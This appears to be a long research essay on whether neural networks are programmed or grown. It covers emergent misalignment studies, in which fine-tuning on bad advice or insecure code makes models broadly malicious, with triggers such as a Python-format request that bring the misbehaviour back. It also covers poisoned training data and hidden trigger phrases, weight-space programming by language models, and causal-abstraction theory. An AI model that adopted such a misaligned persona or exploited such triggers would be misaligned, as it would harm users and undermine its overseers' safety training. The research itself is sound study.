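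Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on bad code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 requests per subject. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a grade contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

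The evidence for the persona account is a pattern of activity, called the "toxic persona", that also appears with quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour, as the account would predict.

Soligo and colleagues explain why training produces the broad change rather than the narrow one. They trained models on harmful data while penalising any change in behaviour on other subjects. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work, describes the resulting models as giving bad medical advice but answering other questions normally. A network can therefore learn the narrow solution. Without the penalty, however, training leads to the general solution, which reaches a lower loss and is less affected by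 small changes to the weights.

This result partly supports each of the three views. The narrow and general solutions have properties that the developers did not choose, and training reliably finds one of the two solutions, which fits the discovery view. A developer who knows about the problem can add a term to the objective and get the other solution, which looks more like programming. But nobody had thought to add that term before seeing the misbehaviour, as we would expect if networks are grown.

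### How dependable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the endings from 0 to 10. To isolate the effect of the security holes, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models did so with both random seeds, and three more did so with only one.

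Size explains some of this. The two models that were consistently affected have 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and the smaller ones were mostly unaffected. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found worse behaviour after insecure-code training in all four of its models. The two open ones have 235 billion and 397 billion weights. The length of training also matters. In the runs that went wrong, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the misalignment as a result of overtraining, which developers can avoid by stopping earlier.

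Researchers can also partly predict which answers will get worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training to predict, with some success, its score on each question afterwards. They also tried 29 schedules for the step size during training. None gave better behaviour at the same or a lower training loss, which suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid by adjusting the step size alone.

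Wang and colleagues found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to stop the misaligned answers to their test questions. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that models could still misbehave after 10,000 such examples if a question resembled the original training data. They brought the misaligned answers back by telling the model to write its reply as Python text.

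Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent with the Python instruction. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

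Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved well on general questions, as in the original experiment, but became misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose. The training was therefore less harmless than it had looked, though the control still shows that changing the requests changes what the model learns.

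Developers cannot rely on reading the data to prevent such effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberately one-sided test that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

### A result can be determined and still be a surprise

People who hold the programmed view can count the random seed and every setting as part of what developers write. In principle, a full record of these, the code and the data would remove all three kinds of underdetermination, because only one set of weights is compatible with it.

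In practice the record has to be extremely detailed. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that share a calculation may add the parts in a different order on each run unless the software prevents it. An incomplete record may be little better than none. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0082 when the starting weights and the data order both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Fixing one of the two therefore removed little of the variation. The Apertus team's launch scripts had missed some of the data files without anyone noticing, so a list of the intended data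 would have been wrong for that run.

A complete record is still useful because developers can repeat a run with one thing changed to find out what caused a fault. But it gives them control over the result only in a weak sense. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, became clearly misaligned with seed 200 but not with seed 100. Someone chose each seed, and the choice affected how the model behaved in that run, but nobody chooses 200 in order to make a model more malicious. A programmer who writes "block this number", by contrast, intends the number to be blocked.

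Determining a result is also different from foreseeing it. The full record fixes the weights before training starts, but developers still have to train the network and test it to learn how it behaves. The same is true of some simple programs, such as the grids of cells that Amodei mentions. Conversely, a developer who has seen the *ReScraper* results can predict which collection of text will produce the better model with a new seed, but can't predict any individual weight.

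Developers can therefore foresee a good deal about the models a recipe tends to produce, particularly their average scores, but much less about how one of those models will respond to a particular prompt, such as one that mentions a fishing trip. If they rerun the recipe with a new seed, they need to repeat the stress tests on the new weights. 100 copies of BERT trained this way had almost the same ordinary score, yet they included one that got every swapped sentence wrong.

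## Networks whose weights are written directly

Nobody can say what each weight in a large trained network means, and much of the argument that networks are grown depends on this. Perhaps any procedure becomes unreadable when written as billions of weights. The cause could also be training, which adjusts all the weights together and leaves no record of why each has its value. Researchers can separate these explanations by studying networks whose weights a person, a compiler or a language model sets directly, without training on data.

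### Compiling code into weights

A person can write a very small network by hand, such as one that recognises when the digits of a number add up to 10. A typical unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. Three such units can take the digit sum and subtract 9, 10 and 11 from it respectively. The network then outputs the first unit's value, minus twice the second's, plus the third's.

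| Digit sum | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 if the digits add up to 10 and 0 otherwise. With more units of the same kind for sums of 0, 20 and 30, the network recognises every four-digit number whose digits add up to a multiple of 10. Its weights are small whole numbers, and the person who wrote them can say what each is for.

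Compilers can write the weights for longer programs. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the programming language RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). It contains only operations that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can carry out. Researchers can use a RASP program to work out how many layers a transformer needs for a task, which helped predict what size of trained transformer would succeed at it.

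In *Tracr* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it to test the tools researchers use to explain networks. Researchers can check a tool's explanation of a compiled network against the original program, but for a trained network they have no known correct explanation to check against. Lindner and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever compile a full language model this way.

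Compiled transformers usually look different from trained ones, partly because they often have more layers than they need. But according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have since translated compiled transformers into versions whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. A network can therefore look trained and still carry out a program that somebody wrote.

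### A language model as the writer

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that a language model could write a network's weights without a compiler. In what they call "weight-space programming", a general-purpose language model reads or changes a network's weights by reasoning about what each part computes or should compute, without a training loop.

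One of their tasks was a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a description of the game and its source code, and asked for all 20,486 weights of a network that plays it. Astra had to answer in a single reply, with no tools, so it could not test the network. The network scored 517. A network with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. On two other games, the trained network scored higher than Astra's, slightly in one (55 to 53) and by a wide margin in the other (89 to 53).

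Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, spent three days checking these results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) obtained three more Breakout networks from Astra, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's ordinary Breakout network scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515, so Astra had not simply reproduced a network from its training data.

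Goworek and colleagues warn that the trained networks were probably a weak comparison. In 2024, Kong and colleagues reported a Breakout score of 679 using the same training method with better settings, although they may have set up and scored the game differently. The results therefore don't show that writing weights works better than training them, even for Breakout.

Ordinary code also did better than written weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a Python program to play Breakout, and the program scored 696, while Astra's networks averaged 457. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released two months before Astra, wrote a program that scored 580 but a network that scored only 31. Models could already devise a good strategy, and in 2026 they became able to express it in weights.

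### Reading a written network back

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Takehi's Breakout network are nonzero, and the network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of the nonzero weights are in the hundreds, which makes the units behave like on/off switches. In a network trained on the same game, nearly every weight is in use and the median size is 0.08.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether anyone could recover the strategy of a Breakout network from its weights, which Astra had written. They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the rules of the game, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The models could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

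The two models also agreed about how the network works. Two units follow the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. This matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network does not use. Models also recovered exact programs from much worse networks, including one that scored 1, so recovering the program did not depend on the network playing well.

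A list of thousands of weights can therefore be as readable as a program, at least to a language model. These weights were readable because of how Astra set them. But Breakout is an easy case, because a short program can play it well.

### Tasks without a short program

For a harder case, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and combined them to match several versions of each digit.

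| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same architecture on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised handwritten digits much better than guessing, which would get about 10 per cent right. But there is no precise rule to write down for recognising handwriting or pedestrians, and the networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

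The averaging method falls between writing weights directly and training them. Its weights come from data, but anyone can see what they mean because each set is a blurred picture of a digit. It is almost 15 percentage points less accurate than the trained network, so the task itself may be a cause of opacity, along with the medium and training. If recognising digits accurately depends on thousands of small regularities, any network that does it well may be hard to summarise, however its weights were set.

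*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compares written and trained weights in a fixed architecture with about 57,000 weights, using 20 unpublished games. Language models read each game's source code and wrote weights for it, with up to three rounds of corrections. The networks written by one of these models, Astra, succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts at new levels, and its Python programs succeeded in all of them. Networks trained on the levels that the language models had seen succeeded in at most 11 per cent.

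The trained networks also depended heavily on how the games looked. One group, trained to imitate perfect play, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at its training levels. When Lehmann redrew the same levels in a new style, this fell to 13 per cent, whereas Astra's written networks lost about one percentage point. Differences in the networks' first layers may explain this. Most of the parts that respond to colour in a written first layer treat many colours alike or repeat one detector for several colours. In the trained first layers, every part responded to all 16 colours in different ways.

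The medium was identical, so it cannot explain this difference. However, the language models had read the rules, while training used only a few levels. Lehmann also trained networks on all the levels and drawing styles, including those used for the test. These networks succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, but only 26 per cent once the colours were swapped.

Random changes of about a ten-millionth of the typical weight cut the written networks' average success from 51 to 31 per cent, and a short period of further training cut it to 4 per cent. When the language models designed the architecture too, 93 per cent of the weights they wrote were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Networks trained from scratch with Astra's architectures succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts. Lehmann calls the written networks "programs in network form", though the rules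 of the experiment encouraged program-like designs by forbidding the language models to fit weights to data or search for them.

### Editing and reading trained weights

Takehi and colleagues drew most attention with a change to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained language model with 0.8 billion weights. They asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it further. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

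Maier (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit did not teach the model any mathematics, and Takehi's team acknowledged this. Qwen often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern of activity produced by two layers and removed that pattern from the weights. The share of responses that hit the limit then fell from 93 to 33 per cent. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck, the score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. Maier also notes that each version of the Qwen experiment was run once and that the results varied strangely. Astra reached 48.1 per cent when it was allowed 50 runs of the model during editing, but only 14.1 per cent when it was allowed 25.

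Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi's team presented several techniques as one. Astra wrote the Breakout network without tools, but for Qwen it wrote Python code and tested the model as it went. Honnibal argues that a single technique that could do both would imply a deep grasp of weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a competent researcher would have repaired Qwen in much the same way, by comparing texts that loop with texts that don't and cutting back the weights most responsible for the looping. Goedecke compares editing weights to editing machine code, which is impressive but rarely the best way to change a program.

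Some edits do add an ability. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a network that had learned to follow combined commands for walking, looking and running, but had seen "jump" only on its own. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that moved the network's representation of "jump" to the average of the other three and added the matching output. This changed 257 weights and raised the network's success on new combinations with "jump" from 0 to 99.8 per cent. The network had already learned to combine words in training, and the program extended that ability to "jump". However, in *WeightBench*, a benchmark of 42 tasks, Marasini and colleagues (2026) found that AI models still lack the precision to patch or compress large language models without severe damage.

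Trained weights have proved harder to read than written ones. Takehi's team found that Astra could name the game a trained network played by looking at its weights, and Goworek and colleagues got the same result. But each weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square of the board and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Goedecke turned those weights into maps of the board with three lines of code, and most of the games are easy to recognise from the maps.

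Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on games of their own. Astra usually identified where things were but missed how the game worked. For example, it identified the nine holes of Whac-A-Mole but concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action. In all ten attempts at another test, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned throughout training, but it never found the phrase that triggered the harmful behaviour.

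Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit with image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified that one network divided its ten outputs into two groups, matching the vehicles and animals in a well-known image dataset. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes in the familiar order, so all its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

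### What a certificate proves

Because written weights tend to be simple, researchers can sometimes prove that a written network is correct. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write 15 networks from plain-language specifications, for tasks such as checking card numbers, converting Roman numerals and finding shortest paths. Their certificates prove that a network gives exactly the right output for every input in a stated range, in the computer's actual arithmetic.

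The first obstacle is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. The standard 32-bit format stores every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly. If a unit's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds total no more than 2^24, then no rounding can occur in any order. The same reasoning works for simple binary fractions such as sixteenths. If every unit passes this check, testing the network on every input in the range amounts to a proof.

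There are 10^16 possible 16-digit card numbers, too many to test one by one. Bhattacharjee's team instead followed the network's running totals digit by digit. Only 145 states can occur, so the proof took a tenth of a second. This works because the weights are simple, and the proof would be much harder for a typical trained network.

Twelve of the 15 networks received exact certificates. One of them, which gives the day of the week for a date, first needed a correction. The model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by one day. Of the other three, one calculates tax to within $1.90, and two interpret noisy signals, a task in which no method is always right.

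The shortest-path network shows how a certificate can reveal a limit that tests miss. It gives the starting point a "closeness" of 4,096. In each round, every other point takes each neighbour's closeness, subtracts the length of the connecting link, and keeps the highest value so far. The distance is 4,096 minus the closeness. Closeness can't fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for any point further away than that.

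Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that, on a chain with links of length 5, the network would make its first error at link 820, because that link takes the total length from 4,095 to 4,100. With links of length 1, the first error came at link 4,097, also as predicted. The network had passed every earlier test on maps of up to 200 points.

A certificate can show that a network meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. As Bhattacharjee's team point out, someone could certify a tax network against an outdated tax schedule. A certificate also covers only the stated range of inputs, and outside that range the network can be wrong without warning. For example, the day-of-week network will name a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist.

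### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose a person writes one network, training produces another, and the two have the same weights. For example, Ann wants the model that computes *w*·*x* + *b* to triple its input, so she types *w* = 3 and *b* = 0. Ben trains the same model on the single example used before, input 2 with target 6. Its random starting weights happen to be 3 and 0, which already fit the example, so training doesn't change them.

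Both networks give 30 for the input 10, and they will agree on every other input if they run on the same machine in the same way. They will also respond identically to the same damage or the same further training. If training had produced one of the fragile networks in Lehmann's study, that network would have been just as fragile.

The explanation of how the two networks work is also the same, since both multiply the input by 3 and add 0. Likewise, the Python program recovered from Astra's Breakout network would describe a trained network with the same weights equally well. Theories of implementation deal with when a program counts as describing what a network does inside. But the weights have these values for different reasons. Ann's weight is 3 because she wanted to triple the input, while Ben's is 3 because it started there and nothing in his example made training change it.

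The intended function may differ as well. If Ben wanted a network that adds 4, his example fits that function too, but the right output for 10 is 14. His network is then faulty and Ann's is correct, although their weights are the same. If Ben, like Ann, wanted to triple the input, both networks are correct.

Ann and Ben also start with different evidence for trusting their networks. Before trying any new input, Ann has good reason to expect 3,000 for an input of 1,000, while Ben has only one example to go on. Once Ben reads the two weights, he knows as much about the outputs as Ann does. A certificate would be equally useful to both, because it depends on the weights and not on how they were set.

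Few people can inspect a large network this completely, so its history remains useful for deciding what to check. A trained network may have learned a shortcut from its data, like the skin-cancer network that relied on doctors' ink. A written one may contain a mistake, like the wrong constant in the day-of-week network, or something harmful that its writer deliberately added. The writer's own account helps, but it needs checking against the weights. Lehmann checked the accounts of five written networks by disabling the parts that the language models had named, and 14 of 17 predictions about the effects were right.

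The clearest difference is authorship. Ann chose the 3, while Ben chose an example and a procedure. But the weights of a directly written network don't have to come from a human. Takehi's team supplied the game and the request, and Astra, itself a trained network, chose the strategy and the numbers.

On the programmed view, Ben's network is a program if Ann's is, as Lord Justice Birss's reasoning implies. But that doesn't mean Ben determined what it does for the input 10.

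The grown view still explains where Ben's weights came from, but a grown network can be readable. A trained network with the same weights as Astra's Breakout network would be as easy to read as the original, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how a real trained network adds numbers. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which describes a written network that steers a real tractor, says that in a trained controller "no one can explain why a single number has its value". This conflates explaining what a number does with explaining why someone chose it. People may discover what a number does in a trained network even though nobody chose it for a reason.

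Writing and training can lead to the same weights, but this supports the discovered view less than it may seem to, because Ben reached them by luck and in practice the two methods often lead to different weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks to check card numbers, using the same architecture as their written network and about 10 million examples. The trained networks got between 49.3 and 51.0 per cent right, which is no better than guessing.

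Training on examples probably failed to find the right weights because knowing only part of a card number doesn't help to tell whether it is valid. If all the digits are random and one is hidden, the chance that the number is valid is still one in ten, whatever the others are. Training builds on small improvements, and here there are almost none to build on. The right weights were among the network's possible settings, and a language model could write them from the rule.

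## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

Language models recovered Python programs from Astra's Breakout network, and these programs chose the same move as the network in every state tested. The programs and the network therefore compute the same function, at least over those states, but they may not go through the same steps. People who call a network a program, or who say that training discovered a way to add, are usually making a claim about the steps.

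To show that a network carries out an algorithm, someone has to specify which activations (the numbers the network's units produce as it runs) stand for which quantities in the algorithm, because nobody can read the steps directly from the weights. Philosophers call the relation between an abstract computation and the system that carries it out "implementation", and they have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly using brains and rocks as examples.

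### The rock in the morning sun

Hilary Putnam proposed the simplest account, on which a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that each step of the computation corresponds to a physical change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account and applies it to a rock in the morning sun. The rock warms from a temperature *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we label *T* and *T* + 2 as "0" and the other two temperatures as "1", the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing a single bit, so on this account it is computing.

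In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) that has no inputs or outputs. His conclusion is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. A system would implement only the automata that give the same output as it does for each input, but there are infinitely many of these. Neural networks have inputs and outputs, so what a network outputs is a matter of fact, but Putnam's argument would let us attribute to it any inner steps that lead to those outputs.

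John Searle argued that an observer assigns 0s and 1s to a system and that they are not physical properties of it, so anything we can describe as manipulating 0s and 1s is a computer. Patrick Hayes replied that the word "computer" would then be empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayes thought real computers are special because the patterns they store can change other stored patterns, like "magic paper" on which the writing alters itself. This criterion distinguishes a laptop from a rock, but it doesn't identify which algorithm the laptop is running.

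### Stricter conditions

Most of Putnam's critics agree that implementation involves a mapping, but they restrict which mappings count. The rock matches the bit-reversing circuit only on one morning. In the evening, it would cool from the same temperature. David Chalmers therefore required the physical states to cause one another in the way the computation describes. The rock fails because the sun, not its earlier temperature, warms it. Chalmers also required each component of the computation to correspond to a separate part of the system, so an algorithm that keeps two intermediate results needs two places to hold them.

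Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism, meaning a system of organised parts that have functions, and computing is one of its own functions. This rules out rocks and explains how a computer can make a mistake. On Chalmers's account, a calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has correctly carried out some other computation, whereas Piccinini can say that it malfunctioned. The functions need not come from a designer, since biologists attribute them to stomachs. Applying this account to a trained network, however, requires explaining what gives a group of neurons its function. One possible explanation is that training strengthened the group because it lowered the loss.

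Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise a "robust mapping account" that is meant to determine whether a system computes by physical considerations, without appeal to a designer or user. Its central condition is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it is matched with. The rock fails this test too, because we can tell from a temperature of *T* + 2 that it has reached the second 0, but we can't tell that from the label "0" alone.

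Only Turner's account needs a designer's specification. Turner defines implementation as the relation between a specification and an artefact. This suits a network compiled by Tracr, because the RASP program is the specification, and if the weights do something else, the compiler has a bug. Turner's account also lets us judge whether a trained network gives the outputs people asked for, but not whether it adds using the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because nobody specified either.

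McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that scientists who study minds almost never have a full specification. They compare these scientists to someone working out the rules of chess by watching games. This observer can infer from the matching size and shape of the front-row pieces that they probably all move the same way, whereas a player who already knows the rules learns nothing from a pawn's shape. Researchers studying a trained network also start with a rough idea, for example that it analyses the grammar of a sentence, and refine it using what they find inside. They need a test of implementation that doesn't require anyone to have written the algorithm down first.

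### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make Chalmers's idea more precise with such a test. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates it from other variables. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

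An algorithm *A* is a causal abstraction of a network *N* if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) = Run(*A*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. *N*ᵢ is the network after the intervention, and "Run" means the values that all the variables then take. In other words, if we intervene on the network and translate the result, we get what the algorithm gives after the corresponding intervention.

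Their example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. For example, a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces get a "yes". A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then checks whether the two results agree.

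Geiger and colleagues wrote a small network by hand that does this for four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄. As in the digit-sum network, each unit outputs a weighted sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The first hidden layer has four units:

- units 1 and 2 compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁
- units 3 and 4 compute *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃

If the numbers in a pair are equal, both of its units are 0. Otherwise, one of them is positive. Let *d*₁ be the sum of units 1 and 2, and *d*₂ the sum of units 3 and 4. The second hidden layer computes *d*₁ − *d*₂, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂, again replacing negative values with 0. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything higher means "no".

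| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), with units 3 and 4 reset to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

The last two rows show the test. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the algorithm finds that the first pair is equal and the second is not, so it answers "no". If we change its second result to "equal", it should answer "yes". When we make the corresponding change in the network by resetting units 3 and 4 from (0, 1) to (0, 0), its answer also changes to "yes".

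In practice, researchers get the replacement values by running the network on a "source" input and copying the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. They then paste these activations into a run on a "base" input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If each of the four numbers is 0 or 1, there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs, and the small network passes all of them for units 3 and 4.

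The match holds only for activations that some input can produce, and no input makes both units of a pair positive. If we forced units 3 and 4 both to 5 in the run on (1, 1, 0, 1), they would be equal, but the output would be 0.1, meaning "no". The translation has to leave such states out.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same puzzle and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate results. They did find a match after a rotation, which describes the same activations along new axes. For two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, the new axes might measure (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. This loses no information, because we can convert back.

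Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a suitable translation of its variables. Whether a network meets this definition depends heavily on which translations count as suitable. They describe a circuit that computes the puzzle's final answer directly from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair is equal, but never uses this record. Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair separately. But we can calculate whether the second pair is equal from the final answer and the unused record, and this gives a reversible translation into the three-step algorithm.

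The corresponding interventions are strange, because changing the result for the first pair means replacing the circuit's rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but acknowledge a strong intuition that it does not.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the translation, which they call an alignment map, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five conditions:

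- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart
- every layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task can be aligned perfectly with the network. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the input from a layer's activations, and then compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the input. After an intervention, it can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce the outputs.

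Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Putnam's mappings did not cover what would have happened in other circumstances, whereas these maps hold under every permitted intervention. Requiring the correct causal structure, as Chalmers did, is therefore not enough to avoid triviality.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. The most complex maps were reversible neural networks. On the first task, the puzzle about pairs, an untrained network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent for the three-step algorithm when they used the most complex map.

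The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the example prompt, Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with randomly weighted models of every size at 100 per cent accuracy. The 410-million-weight model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. The two smallest models never learn the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm.

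Sutter and colleagues failed to find an accurate map for one algorithm, which copies the first object of the puzzle and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent whichever map they used. They suspect that their maps were too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information. Finding a map can therefore be hard even when one exists. But we learn little about the network from high accuracy with a powerful map if an untrained network can reach the same accuracy.

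### Counting the explanations

The problem can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a circuit might be performing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

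As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These tasks are unusually simple. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four functions. Nobody can count the explanations for a network as large as a language model. It does far more than these small networks, which may rule out many explanations, but it also has far more neurons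 in which to find them.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, and many researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. They expect networks to store information in a form that later layers can easily read. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's ability, as we would hope. But Sutter and colleagues said they could not turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

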